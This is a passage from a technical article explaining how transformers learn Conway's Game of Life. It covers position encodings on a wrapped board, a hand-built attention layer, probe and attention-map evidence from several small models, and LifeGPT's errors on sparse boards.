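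These distances hold for the 900 interior cells. The other 124 cells lie on the border, and some of their neighbours are on the opposite edge because the board wraps around as a torus. For a cell in the first column, the left neighbour is the last cell of the same row, which comes later in the string and so is only 996 tokens back. The table gives the distances for all cells except the four corners, where a row change and a column change combine. Distances that change at the border are in bold.

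| Current state of | Interior | First column | Last column | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-left neighbour | 1,060 | **1,028** | 1,060 | **36** | 1,060 |
| Neighbour above | 1,059 | 1,059 | 1,059 | **35** | 1,059 |
| Upper-right neighbour | 1,058 | 1,058 | **1,090** | **34** | 1,058 |
| Left neighbour | 1,028 | **996** | 1,028 | 1,028 | 1,028 |
| The cell itself | 1,027 | 1,027 | 1,027 | 1,027 | 1,027 |
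| Right neighbour | 1,026 | 1,026 | **1,058** | 1,026 | 1,026 |
| Lower-left neighbour | 996 | **964** | 996 | 996 | **2,020** |
| Neighbour below | 995 | 995 | 995 | 995 | **2,019** |
| Lower-right neighbour | 994 | 994 | **1,026** | 994 | **2,018** |

The model predicts each token from the position of the one before it, so every distance is one token shorter. This shift is the same for all cells and doesn't affect the problem.

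Several distances in the table have two meanings. A cell 996 tokens back is the lower-left neighbour of an interior cell but the left neighbour of a cell in the first column. Life's rule doesn't depend on how the neighbours are arranged, so confusing the two meanings matters less than one might expect. In the first column, a model that used the nine interior distances everywhere would still read eight of the nine correct cells. It would read the last cell of the row two above (1,060 tokens back) instead of the last cell of the row below (964 tokens back).

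Reading one wrong cell still causes many errors. On a random half-full board, the wrong cell differs from the correct one half the time, and an error of one in the neighbour count changes the next state in about 38% of cases, so the model would get about 19% of the first column wrong.

The top and bottom rows would be worse, because all three neighbours beyond the edge would be missing. The three upper distances lead from the top row to the task statement or to before the start of the string, and the three lower distances lead from the bottom row mostly to cells of the next board that the model has already written.

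### Why distance alone is ambiguous

LifeGPT's rotary positions are one-dimensional (1D), because they run along the flattened sequence. They treat the numbers in a query or key as pairs, and each pair as an arrow in a plane. Each arrow turns by a fixed angle θ per token. If a query's arrow starts at angle α and sits at position *i*, and a key's arrow starts at angle β and sits at position *j*, that pair adds

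$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\alpha-\beta+(i-j)\,\theta\big)$$

to the match between them. Different pairs turn at different speeds, so a head can combine them to favour a particular distance. But *i* and *j* appear only as the difference *i* − *j*.

In the first layer, a token's vector contains only its own symbol. A 0 in the first column and a 0 in the middle of the board therefore produce the same queries, and the rotation makes their attention depend on distance in the same way. The encoding doesn't indicate that the left neighbour is 996 tokens back for the cell in the first column and 1,028 back for the cell in the middle. Later layers could adjust for the border only if earlier layers had computed each cell's position.

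Two obvious remedies are learned absolute positions and 2D rotary positions. With learned absolute positions, the model adds a separate trainable vector to the token embedding at each place in the sequence, so tokens in the first column can differ from the others before the first layer. With 2D rotary positions, some coordinate pairs rotate according to the row and others according to the column, so the query-key match depends separately on the row difference and the column difference.

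### Position encodings compared on Life

Guo and Liu compared these schemes on an 8×8 torus. Their model reads eight successive boards, or frames, and predicts the next eight, one cell at a time. The sixteen frames make a sequence of 1,024 tokens, with no markers between rows or frames. Their main measure is rollout accuracy, the fraction of rollouts with no wrong cells.

They use the same testbed for rules the model has not seen, which it must infer from the earlier frames. In this comparison the rule is always Life, so the latest frame contains everything the model needs. The experiment is therefore a fairly clean test of whether the model can find the neighbours and apply a rule it has had ample opportunity to learn.

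All the models in the comparison have two layers and represent each token with a vector of 64 numbers. Guo and Liu trained each version three times from different random seeds, for 40,000 steps with 512 sequences per step, and tested it on 512 rollouts.

| Position encoding | Rollout accuracy for each seed | One-step errors on border cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1D rotary | 39.2%, 39.6%, 38.6% | 95.4% |
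| 2D rotary | 100%, 100%, 100% | No errors |
| 2D rotary with period 8 | 100%, 100%, 99.8% | 0 of 1 |
| 2D rotary with period 16 | 100%, 100%, 100% | No errors |
| 2D rotary, detuned by half an integer | 100%, 98.4%, 100% | 6 of 8 |
| Learned absolute | 100%, 100%, 100% | No errors |

The model with 1D rotary positions completed 39.1% of rollouts on average, while the ordinary 2D version completed all of them. Bad luck in training is unlikely to explain the 1D model's low score, because its three seeds differed by only one percentage point. This is the strongest comparison in the table because both models have 100,289 parameters and started training from the same initial weights.

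The version with learned positions was also perfect, but it has 165,825 parameters. The extra 65,536 are the table of positions, which stores 64 numbers for each of 1,024 places, so Guo and Liu treat this version as a reference, not a matched control. Larger transformers with learned positions, up to 6.6 million parameters, were also perfect on Life.

### Errors at the border

The last column of the table comes from a separate test in which the model always received the correct earlier tokens. In an ordinary rollout, a wrong cell can cause further errors around it, but in this test an error on the border can't result from an earlier error elsewhere.

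The 28 border cells accounted for 95.4% of the 1D model's errors, so a border cell was about 27 times as likely to be wrong as an interior cell. In Guo and Liu's layout, a cell's left neighbour in the previous frame is normally 65 tokens back, but for a cell in the first column it is 57 tokens back. They point out that there is always some cell at both distances, so distance alone doesn't determine which one is the left neighbour.

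Errors concentrated at the border may be a sign that a model uses the same procedure at every cell, although in other cases errors concentrated in one part of the board can suggest different procedures in different places. A model that used the same distances to find every cell's neighbours would do well in the interior and badly on the border, where those distances don't give the same neighbours, whereas a model with a separate table for each position would have no particular reason to fail there.

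The 1D model probably didn't follow the interior distances rigidly, though. A model that did would make several border errors in almost every frame on busy boards and would rarely complete a rollout. The trained model completed about two in five rollouts, so either it partly compensated for the wrap-around or many boards had gone quiet by the ninth frame. Splitting the errors by side would help to test the explanation, because rigid use of the interior distances should cause different errors on different sides. From the top row, these distances lead to the bottom row of a frame one step too old, and from the bottom row they lead to the new frame's top row.

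It is less obvious why ordinary 2D rotary positions work, since they don't represent the torus either. The left neighbour of an interior cell is one column to the left, but the left neighbour of a first-column cell is seven columns to the right. A gap of seven columns exists only between the first and last columns of an 8×8 board, so a model can use it to recognise the edge, whereas a gap of 57 tokens occurs everywhere.

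Guo and Liu also tried an encoding that does represent the torus. With a period of eight, rotating by seven columns one way gives the same angle as rotating by one column the other way, so the left neighbour is at the same relative angle from every column. They predicted that this version would beat the other 2D versions, but it didn't. The versions with deliberately wrong periods averaged between 99.4% and 100%, and the one with a period of 16 made no errors. The improvement came from separating rows and columns, and the model could learn the wrap-around itself.

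Guo and Liu say that their argument concerns what the encodings can express and that they have not located a mechanism in the trained models. The controlled comparison shows that the choice of encoding caused the difference in accuracy, but not which heads find the neighbours or whether the successful models use the column gaps described above.

### LifeGPT's errors near the edges

LifeGPT also uses 1D rotary positions, and Berkovich and Buehler noticed something similar in its rare errors when they ran it for many steps. It tended to fail on boards that were mostly dead, with small clusters of live cells near the edges. They suggest that the model may have struggled with the joined edges of the torus on sparse boards.

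A common cause is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. LifeGPT failed on only three of the ten test boards at temperature 0, and its first mistakes involved only one or two cells each. Those boards were also sparse, which could explain the errors instead. Berkovich and Buehler suggest more varied training boards as a remedy, including boards whose parts have very different densities. One could test the two explanations by sliding each failed board across the torus until the live cells were in the middle. The edge would be the likely cause if the error disappeared, and the pattern itself would be if the error moved with it.

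LifeGPT handles the wrap-around far better than Guo and Liu's small 1D model. It got all 124 border cells right on 109 of its 110 random test boards, and most of those boards were sparse enough that regular misreadings of the border would have shown. In *AutomataGPT*, Berkovich and colleagues also used rotary positions on flattened boards, with six layers and a 16×16 torus, and the model predicted 98.5% of next boards perfectly. A transformer can therefore learn the border from a 1D encoding, though the encoding makes it harder.

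The number of layers is one likely reason. LifeGPT has twelve, against two in Guo and Liu's comparison, so it has more layers in which to work out a cell's position before collecting its neighbours. Guo and Liu's 1D models improved greatly with four layers instead of two and twice the width, although Guo and Liu measured this on unfamiliar rules.

LifeGPT's string also has brackets around each board, and a cell's distance from the opening bracket determines its row and column. In principle, an early layer could use that distance to mark the cells of the first column, and later layers could then attend to the right positions for those cells' left neighbours. Guo and Liu's sequences have no brackets. The causal mask gives a weaker clue to position, because the first token can attend only to itself and each later token can attend to one more token than the one before it. Guo and Liu note that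 other researchers' decoders have recovered positions from the mask, but their own model without any position encoding failed to do so usefully on unfamiliar rules. It is not known whether LifeGPT uses its brackets this way, but a probe for a cell's column could help to answer that.

### What learned positions cost

Learned absolute positions solve the problem on Life, but training has to build the grid's layout into the vectors. The initial table doesn't encode that places 13 and 14 are next to each other, or that place 13 on one frame is the same cell as place 77 on the next. Guo and Liu's models processed about 20 million sequences during training, whereas LifeGPT had only 10,000 distinct pairs of boards. The perfect scores don't show that learned positions would work as well with so little data.

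The table's clearest drawback is that it suits only one grid size. A table with 1,024 entries has no vector for position 1,025, so the model can't read a longer sequence without new position vectors. Changing the grid size also changes which cell a position refers to. Token 9 is the first cell of the second row on an 8×8 board, but it is in the middle of the first row on a 16×16 board. A model that had learned the 8×8 layout would collect the wrong neighbours on the larger board.

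1D rotary positions don't need a fixed-size position table, but the number of tokens back to the neighbour above still changes with the board's width. 2D rotary positions should transfer better in the interior, where the neighbour above is always one row up. But at the border, the gap between the first and last columns grows from 7 on an 8×8 board to 15 on a 16×16 board, and a model trained on 8×8 boards has never seen a gap of 15. Guo and Liu ran all their Life tests on 8×8 boards, so these are predictions based on how the encodings work, not experimental results.

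Lo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization*, provide some evidence on how grid size affects accuracy in much larger models. They fine-tuned GLM-4-9B, a general language model, to predict the next Life board from text, and Glyph, which connects a GLM model to an image encoder, to predict it from pictures of the same boards. When they trained and tested on boards of the same size, accuracy with text fell from 86.5% on 4×4 boards to 46.6% on 8×8 boards, while accuracy with pictures stayed above 99.7%. These figures must be the percentage of whole boards predicted correctly, since predicting "dead" everywhere would get more than 46.6% of cells right.

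The gap fits the idea that flattening hides the neighbours, but the two models also differ in their image encoder. To separate these explanations, Lo and colleagues used another task, swapping the rows and columns of a matrix. The image model did worse when given a picture of the flattened text than when given the matrix in its normal layout, and worse than the text model. On that task, at least, the advantage came from the layout rather than from using pictures. They did not repeat the check on Life.

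Lo and colleagues trained a text model and a picture model on a mixture of 4×4, 5×5 and 6×6 boards. As the boards grew within that range, the text model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 70.9%, while the picture model's stayed at 99.5% or above. Both models lost accuracy on boards larger than those in training, even though the pictures laid the cells out in 2D, with neighbours next to each other.

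## Counting neighbours and applying the threshold: what attention maps and probes show

Once a model has found a cell's neighbours, it still has to compute the cell's next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Jacob Springer explained in TechTalks' *Why neural networks struggle with the Game of Life* (2020) that researchers can write a correct network for Life by hand and compare trained networks with it. Springer and Kenyon did this for convolutional networks, and it is also possible for a transformer with a single layer.

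### A hand-built layer

Suppose that every cell of the current board has its own token, and that the layer has to work out each cell's next state at that token. One attention head gives a weight of 1/9 to each cell in the 3×3 neighbourhood, including the centre, and no weight to any other cell. If the value is 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one, the head outputs the mean of the neighbourhood:

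$$m = \frac{n+s}{9}$$

Here *s* is the cell's own state and *n* is its neighbour count. The programmer Inigo Quilez similarly rewrote Life around 2016 as a 3×3 filter followed by a threshold function.

The mean is not quite enough, because when four of the nine cells are live, the centre keeps its current state. The layer therefore needs *s* as well. Transformers keep it available through a residual connection, which adds the attention output to the vector that was already there. The feed-forward network can then combine the two numbers:

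$$x = 18m - s = 2n + s$$

Each of the 18 situations gives a different *x*, from 0 for a dead cell with no live neighbours to 17 for a live cell with eight. The three situations that lead to a live cell have consecutive values: 5 for a live cell with two live neighbours, 6 for a dead cell with three and 7 for a live cell with three.

Four ReLU units can test for this. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). The layer computes

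$$y = \text{ReLU}(x-4) - \text{ReLU}(x-5) - \text{ReLU}(x-7) + \text{ReLU}(x-8)$$

which is 1 for 5, 6 and 7 and 0 for the other whole numbers.

The dead cell above the middle of the blinker has three live neighbours, so *m* = 3/9 and *x* = 6. The four units output 2, 1, 0 and 0, so *y* = 2 − 1 = 1 and the cell is born. For a live cell with four live neighbours, *m* = 5/9 and *x* = 10 − 1 = 9. The units output 5, 4, 2 and 1, so *y* = 5 − 4 − 2 + 1 = 0 and the cell dies.

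In Life, the factor of 18 can stay fixed because the average always covers nine cells. A construction in the University of Notre Dame's *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) averages over a growing number of tokens, so it needs an extra step to recover the sum.

LifeGPT would need a second attention head to fetch a cell's current state, because the token it uses to predict the cell's next state doesn't contain the current one.

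A transformer could also use a lookup table. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, proved that one layer can run any one-dimensional automaton in which a cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. In the construction, two heads each fetch one neighbour, and eight ReLU units detect the eight possible neighbourhoods. The same design for Life would need eight heads and 512 units. LifeGPT has eight heads in each layer and, if its feed-forward networks are the usual size, 1,024 units, so it is large enough for either method.

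*Loom Game of Life* demonstrates a third way for a transformer to compute Life. Its transformer has weights that were constructed rather than trained, and it works as a small general-purpose computer. It runs Life on a 4×4 grid by executing a C program compiled to 570 instructions. We therefore can't infer how a trained transformer computes Life just from the fact that it can.

### How much attention can leak

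The hand-built head gives distant cells no weight, but a trained head's attention weights are always positive, so they can only approach zero. The calculation below illustrates how much attention can go to distant cells before the hand-built layer makes a mistake. It does not measure a trained model.

Suppose the head gives a total weight of ε to cells outside the neighbourhood and shares the rest equally among the nine cells inside it. Let *d* be the density of the rest of the board, with the leaked attention spread evenly over it. The mean becomes

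$$m' = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{n+s}{9} + \varepsilon d$$

and the feed-forward network, which still computes 18 times the mean minus *s*, gets

$$x' = x + 2\varepsilon\,(9d - n - s)$$

A neighbourhood as dense as the rest of the board would contain 9*d* live cells. The leak therefore raises the apparent count on crowded boards and lowers it on sparse ones.

The answer flips when *x*′ crosses 4.5 or 7.5, where *y* is exactly ½. The most vulnerable cells are dead ones next to these limits. A dead cell with two live neighbours has *x* = 4 and wrongly comes to life if 2ε(9*d* − 2) is more than ½. A dead cell with four has *x* = 8 and wrongly comes to life if 2ε(4 − 9*d*) is more than ½. Every other situation tolerates a larger leak, so the limit for the whole layer is

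$$\varepsilon_{\max} = \frac{1}{4\,\max(9d-2,\; 4-9d)}$$

| Density of the rest of the board | Largest safe leak | First cells to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | Dead, four live neighbours |
| 0.2 | 11.4% | Dead, four live neighbours |
| 0.33 | 25% | Dead, two or four live neighbours |
| 0.5 | 10% | Dead, two live neighbours |
| 0.8 | 4.8% | Dead, two live neighbours |
| 1 | 3.6% | Dead, two live neighbours |

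A leak that causes no errors on a board one-third full can thus be seven times too large on a nearly full one. Uneven weights inside the neighbourhood can also cause errors. If one neighbour's weight is about 30% too high and the other eight cells' weights are equally reduced to compensate, the model wrongly predicts that some dead cells with two live neighbours will come to life.

To keep the attention that leaks to distant cells below 3.6% on a 16×16 board, the head must give each cell in the neighbourhood about 740 times as much weight as each distant cell. On a 32×32 board the ratio is about 3,000. Attention weights grow exponentially with the query-key score, so the gap between the scores of neighbourhood and distant cells only has to rise from 6.6 to 8.0.

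Training on boards of about the same density could also hide a leak, because the feed-forward network could shift its thresholds to compensate. The model would then make mistakes only on sparser or denser boards. The early version of LifeGPT that learned from half-full boards and did badly on sparse ones might have had this problem, although Berkovich and Buehler report no attention data that could confirm it. The errors would be a clue, because the apparent counts would be too low on sparse boards, so live cells with two live neighbours would die and dead cells with four would come to life.

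### A small transformer with 3×3 attention

The blog post *Transformer neural net learns to run Conway's Game of Life just from examples* (2025) describes a trained model that resembles the hand-built layer. Its author, montebicyclelo, explained the model in a Hacker News discussion republished by frontpage. The model learned from randomly generated boards and has a learned position vector for each cell. It predicts each cell's next state from that cell's own token, whereas LifeGPT writes out the next board symbol by symbol. The largest boards on which training succeeded were 16×16.

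The post shows the model's attention matrix, where each row contains the weights that one cell's token gives to every other token. The large weights form diagonal stripes. On a flattened board 16 cells wide, a 3×3 neighbourhood would produce this pattern, because an interior cell's neighbours are 1, 15, 16 and 17 tokens away in each direction. The author compared the learned matrix with one calculated by hand to average each neighbourhood, and concluded that the model approximates a 3×3 average.

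The author also trained linear probes on the tokens after attention and recovered both the number of live neighbours and the cell's previous state, the two quantities that the hand-built layer combines. A classifier then turns each token into the cell's next state.

The stripes in the attention matrix show where the attention goes, but not what information it moves. The count probe's success shows that the information arrived, and the stripes suggest how. Together they make a good case that this model gathers neighbours and counts them, though only for a training run that worked. The author found training very sensitive to the random seed and the settings. The loss hardly improved for a long time and then fell suddenly, which the author tentatively attributes to the difficulty of finding the 3×3 average. In an animation of training, the attention pattern filled in faster once parts of it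 were in place.

### Whether sampling is enough

The author initially considered the model converged once it had predicted 1,024 training batches perfectly and run 100 games of 100 steps without an error. On Hacker News, the writer Gwern objected that such a sample isn't "water-tight", since a small numerical error could still give a wrong result in a rare case, and suggested testing every possible 3×3 pattern instead. The author then extended the test to 10,000 games of 100 steps, and the model made no errors in those million steps.

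Neural networks sometimes get just one rare case wrong. Guo and Liu found this in convolutional networks that had to work out unfamiliar rules. Every imperfect run lacked a working detector for one of the two rarest situations, each covering about 0.2% of cells. Neither longer training nor a wider network fixed the problem.

The larger test would almost certainly have exposed such an error, though. If its 10,000 start boards of 16×16 cells were about half full, they would contain each of the 512 neighbourhoods about 5,000 times, so a model that always got one of them wrong could not have passed.

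In reply to Gwern, the author pointed out that a cell's position and the states of distant cells can both affect this model's attention weights. The model could therefore handle a neighbourhood correctly on one board and wrongly on another, and testing all 512 neighbourhood patterns would not rule that out. An exhaustive test would have to cover all 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁷⁷ boards.

In a version designed to be checked completely, a fixed 3×3 average replaced the learned attention, and the rest of the network was trained. The classifier then receives information only from the cell's own neighbourhood, and this version got all 512 possible 3×3 patterns right. If the position vectors also reach the classifier, a complete check has to repeat those patterns at each of the 256 positions, which is still only 131,072 cases.

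The ablation shows that, given an accurate average, the rest of the network can learn Life's rule exactly. This partly answers another commenter, constantcrying, who objected that the attention matrix is only one part of the model and the other weights might not implement the rule. But the fixed-attention version is a separately trained model, so its perfect score doesn't carry over to the original. A more direct test would put the exact average into the original model without retraining it. If the predictions stayed correct, the rest of that model would be treating its learned attention as a 3×3 average.

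The picture of the attention matrix can't show whether the approximation is good enough. On a 16×16 board, a 3.6% leak spread over the 247 distant cells gives each a weight of about 0.014%, while each cell in the neighbourhood gets about 11%. The leak would be invisible in the picture but could still change an answer in the hand-built layer.

The 10,000 games are stronger evidence. With no failures in 10,000 independent games, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 games from similar start boards would contain an error. Successive boards in a game resemble each other, so the million steps don't make this limit a hundred times lower. Random Life boards also tend to thin out as they run, so the test probably included few very crowded boards after the first step. The hand-built layer tolerates the smallest leak on those crowded boards.

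A proof could cover all boards at once instead of checking each one. The hand-built layer is correct on every board if the nine cells of the neighbourhood share their weight equally and the leak always stays below 1/28, or about 3.6%. A similar limit for a trained model would depend on that model's own thresholds and would have to hold for the attention weights produced by any possible board.

### Local attention without clean counts

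In *Interfere*, plugyawn got a less tidy result from a larger model, a transformer with 25 million parameters trained on several Life-like rules. It has eight layers, eight heads per layer and 2D rotary positions. Every sequence starts with 18 bits that specify the rule, presumably one for each combination of a cell's state and its number of live neighbours, followed by the current board and the next board. The model has to fill in hidden cells of the next board. It was trained on about 0.6 billion tokens, until it fitted the data almost perfectly.

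The first two layers developed strong local attention. About five of every eight heads attended to nearby cells, and the others attended far away. By the last layer, most of the local attention had disappeared. We would expect this pattern from a model that gathers neighbours early and then works on each cell separately, but other explanations are possible. Some of the distant attention must be useful, because the model has to read the rule bits at the start of the sequence. plugyawn also saw stripes in the attention maps and suspected that the 2D rotary positions caused them, but had not yet tested this with an ablation.

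Linear probes worked less well than plugyawn had expected, and the model did "not cleanly encode exact neighbor counts". Later layers weren't consistently easier to read than earlier ones. In the early layers, the direction of greatest variation in the activations separated live cells from dead ones. The input already contains that information, so this separation doesn't show that the model has computed anything.

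plugyawn's explanation for the weak count probes is that thresholds matter more than exact values in Life. For a model trained only on Life, this is a good argument. Such a model never has to tell five live neighbours from six, because both always lead to a dead cell. It needs at most four groups of counts, namely 0–1, 2, 3 and 4–8. A network that kept only these groups could follow Life's rule perfectly, although no probe could recover the exact count from it.

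The argument is weaker for Interfere's own model, which has to follow more than one rule. If another rule treats five and six live neighbours differently, the model has to distinguish them. It could still merge counts that the current rule treats alike, since it can read the rule bits before it processes the board. How much merging we should expect depends on which rules were in the training data.

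### What a count probe can show

On a random half-full board, a probe that always answers "four" would be right 27% of the time, because 70 of the 256 arrangements of neighbours contain exactly four live cells. If a token's vector records only which of the four groups the count falls in, a count probe can be right at most 63% of the time. Its best answers are one, two, three and four, which are right for 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 = 162 of the 256 arrangements.

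A second probe, trained to read the state of one particular neighbour, such as the cell directly above, helps distinguish counting neighbours from using a lookup table. The accompanying table gives the highest score any probe could achieve on half-full boards if the vector contained the cell's own state and the information listed.

| Information about the neighbours | Exact count | State of one neighbour |
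|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 50% |
| The cell's next state only | 49% | 58% |
| Count group (0–1, 2, 3 or 4–8) | 63% | 64% |
| Exact count | 100% | 64% |
| Every neighbour's state | 100% | 100% |

A model can therefore apply the rule perfectly even if a count probe scores only 60%. A score of 49% looks much better than chance, but could come from a vector that contains only the answer. A perfect score doesn't show whether the model counts neighbours or keeps the whole neighbourhood for a lookup table. The second probe can help distinguish these two cases. If it reads one neighbour's state correctly more than 64% of the time, the vector must contain more than the count.

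Gray made a similar measurement on one-dimensional automata. Two-layer transformers learned a rule under which a cell's next state depends on whether the number of live cells among itself and its two neighbours is odd or even. Gray left one of the eight neighbourhoods out of the direct training signal, and the models chosen for analysis still got it right every time. Yet after the first layer, linear probes could read the left and right neighbours' states with only 75.4% and 75.3% accuracy. Those scores barely changed after the second layer, but a probe could then read the cell's next state with 98.4% accuracy.

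We would expect a score of 75% if the first layer stored only the sum of the two neighbours. Half the time both neighbours are in the same state, which can be read from the sum. The other half, one is live and one is dead, and the sum doesn't show which is which, so the probe's accuracy falls to chance. The weak probe result may therefore be a sign of counting. This interpretation is an inference from the score, since Gray describes the neighbours only as partly decodable. A noisy copy of each neighbour could produce the same score.

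The form of the probe matters too. Suppose a vector stores the count as a single number. A linear probe can estimate that number or choose the most likely of the nine counts, but a linear yes-or-no probe for "exactly three" will fail, just as it would on the raw board. Guo and Liu gave their detectors two small ReLU layers after the convolution for this reason. A weak result from a linear yes-or-no probe would be little evidence about whether the network had counted.

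The Interfere description gives neither the probe scores nor the type of probe, so we can't tell which row of the table its model resembles. A score of 60% would fit a model that keeps only the count groups, while 90% would mean that the model keeps most of the information about the exact count. The discussion of the Life transformer doesn't give probe scores either. Both projects are informal, and neither reports comparing its probes with probes on an untrained copy of the model. The evidence is stronger for the model that averages 3×3 neighbourhoods, because its attention pattern, probes and long error-free runs all support the same conclusion.

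Their different probe results don't necessarily conflict. In the small model, the probes read the tokens after attention, where the classifier still needs the count. Interfere's model has eight layers, so it could turn a count into a yes-or-no answer early, or spread the information over several layers.

### Interventions

Attention maps and probes show correlations with a prediction, but not its causes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers must test with ablations or similar methods. For Interfere, a natural first test would be to switch off the local heads in the first two layers, then the same number of distant heads instead, and compare how much each change worsens the predictions.

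Guo and Liu found that, in one of their models for unfamiliar rules, attention to past situations that differed by one live neighbour was between 16 and 38 times as high for incorrectly predicted cells as for correctly predicted ones. A near miss in the count could plausibly cause an error this way, but they point out that the pattern doesn't identify a unique mechanism.

Researchers went further with the Othello model. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* recounts how they trained probes to read the state of the board from the model's activations, then used the probes to change the represented board. The equivalent test in Life would be to raise a dead cell's internal count from two to three, but neither montebicyclelo's comments nor the Interfere description reports such a test.

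*Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), a newer study of cellular automata, combines probes with interventions. Its transformers, however, have to infer a hidden rule, so they need a second stage that looks up earlier examples. The study worked out by hand which cells each of the two layers should attend to before masking those cells in trained models. As a control, it masked the same number of randomly chosen cells. The results supported both stages of the predicted circuit.

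In the same study, one of the models was tested on a one-dimensional automaton with three-cell neighbourhoods. Its activations clustered by neighbourhood after the first layer and by next state after the second layer's attention. A model that has to infer arbitrary rules needs to keep the arrangement of the neighbours, because the hidden rule may depend on it, but a model trained only on Life does not. If the Life model's activations clustered by neighbour count, regardless of the neighbours' arrangement, that would be direct evidence that it had kept the count and discarded the arrangement.

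## Boards unlike the training boards

Nobody has published probes or attention maps of LifeGPT, so the best clue to how it works is its performance on boards unlike its training boards. The most revealing case is the early version, which was trained on half-full boards and did badly on sparse ones.

### LifeGPT at different densities

Berkovich and Buehler compared two versions of LifeGPT, each trained for 50 epochs. For the half-full version, a simulated coin flip set each cell of every start board, so nearly all of the 10,000 training boards should have been between 44% and 56% live. The all-density version, which is the final LifeGPT, was trained on boards ranging from empty to full.

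They tested both versions at temperature 1 on 110 random boards, from empty to full. The all-density version got all but one board exactly right. The half-full version got more than 99.5% of cells right at densities from about 0.4 to 1, but still made some errors there. Its accuracy dropped at densities between about 0.1 and 0.3, falling below 80% of cells on some boards, and recovered below 0.1.

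The recovery on nearly empty boards and the high scores on very crowded boards mean little, because a model that always predicts "dead" also does well on both. The results at densities between 0.1 and 0.6 are more informative. The half-full version predicted the next board well at densities of 0.4 to 0.6, where that board has many live cells, but not at densities of 0.1 to 0.3.

### Were births too rare to learn?

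Berkovich and Buehler suggest that the half-full version had not properly learned births. They point out that births have the most specific condition in the rule, so the other cases would appear more often during training.

Births are indeed the rarest of the four possible changes on half-full boards. They make up 56/512, or about 11%, of cells, compared with 16% for survivals, 34% for deaths and 39% for dead cells that stay dead. But 11% of 10.24 million cells is still about 1.1 million births. The all-density training set has fewer. Averaged over all densities, the share of births is

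$$\int_0^1 56\,p^3(1-p)^6\,dp = \frac{1}{15} \approx 6.7\%$$

which comes to about 680,000. The version that saw fewer births was the one that learned to predict them everywhere.

The half-full version's scores are also evidence against the explanation. The table compares them with the expected scores of two simple models, one that gets everything right except births and one that always predicts "dead".

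| Density | Births | Survivals | Score if every birth is missed | Score of "always dead" | Half-full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 99% | 99% | Fairly high |
| 0.1 | 3% | 2% | 97% | 95% | Poor, below 80% on some boards |
| 0.2 | 12% | 9% | 88% | 79% | Poor, below 80% on some boards |
| 0.3 | 18% | 17% | 82% | 66% | Poor, below 80% on some boards |
| 0.4 | 17% | 20% | 83% | 64% | Above 99.5% |
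| 0.5 | 11% | 16% | 89% | 73% | Above 99.5% |

Births are about as common at a density of 0.2 as at 0.5. To score above 99.5% at a density of 0.5, the model must have predicted more than 95% of births there correctly. A model whose only mistake was to miss every birth would still average at least 82% at any density, so a score below 80% probably involves other mistakes too.

### Why a local rule does not fit the failure

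All 512 possible neighbourhoods are equally likely on half-full boards. If the half-full version's prediction for each cell had depended only on that cell's neighbourhood, an accuracy above 99.5% would therefore mean that it was wrong on at most two of them.

Getting two neighbourhoods wrong could greatly reduce accuracy on sparse boards only if one of them were the empty neighbourhood, with all nine cells dead. That neighbourhood covers 13% of cells at a density of 0.2 and 39% at 0.1. No other neighbourhood covers more than 4.3% of cells at these densities, so getting two of the others wrong would still leave an accuracy of at least 91%. If the model had got the empty neighbourhood wrong, it would have done worst on nearly empty boards, where that neighbourhood covers even more cells, but its accuracy recovered there.

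Random sampling wouldn't make a local rule fit the results. If the model had a chance of error on some neighbourhoods, rather than always getting them wrong, the same calculation would still put its accuracy at 89% or more. Using a separate table for each position wouldn't make a local rule fit either, because the same averages apply across positions.

So the predictions must have depended on something outside the neighbourhood. In training, the overall density was always close to one half, so a model could rely on that density without being penalised. Attention to distant cells would have this kind of effect, but in its simplest form it should also have caused visible errors on boards about 70% full, where the model did well. The predictions may also have depended on the part of the next board already generated. During training, the model's input never included its own mistakes, so a few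 wrong cells early in a sparse board could have caused errors in later ones.

A more direct test would copy the same sparse 5×5 patch onto two boards, one otherwise empty and one otherwise half full. The patch contains the whole neighbourhoods of its nine inner cells, so under a local rule those cells must have the same next states on both boards. Any difference in the model's predictions for them would show that distant cells affect its output. Berkovich and Buehler didn't run this test on either version.

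The all-density version lacks the density dependence that showed the other version had no local rule, but it may not have a local rule either. Training on every density may have led the model to use only the neighbourhood, or it may have taught the model to correct for density. Both would produce the same scores on random boards.

### What else differed between the two versions

The versions differed in training method as well as training boards. Berkovich and Buehler trained the half-full version without forgetful causal masking, which hides some earlier tokens. They probably also used larger batches for it, since they later shrank the batches to make room for the masking.

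Batch size can greatly affect accuracy on Life. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer that applies one small block of layers repeatedly to predict Life boards several steps ahead. Every weight update used 8,192 examples. In tests outside the training distribution, the model predicted 63.2% of boards correctly when it had processed each update's examples all at once, and 37.7% when it had processed them in four groups and combined the results. LifeGPT is a different model with far smaller batches, but this result is a reason to consider batch size there too.

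Still, the order of events suggests that the training boards were the main cause of the collapse on sparse boards. Berkovich and Buehler report that performance improved when they switched to the full range of densities. They trained models on all densities before adding the masking, and they don't describe another collapse on sparse boards. Training a model on half-full boards with the masking would settle the question.

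Because the experiment sampled at temperature 1, it also doesn't show whether the half-full version was confidently wrong on sparse boards or merely unsure. If that version had given every correct state on a sparse board a probability of 80%, about 20% of the sampled cells would have been wrong, whereas at temperature 0 none would have been.

Springer and Kenyon found that the density of the training boards affects how often convolutional networks train successfully. Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, designed a single 64×64 training board for a convolutional network with only 23 parameters. They filled a 32×32 block with chosen patterns and reflected it in both directions so that the network would see each pattern in several orientations. For comparison, they trained the same network on fresh random boards with a density of 38%, which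 stays roughly the same after one step.

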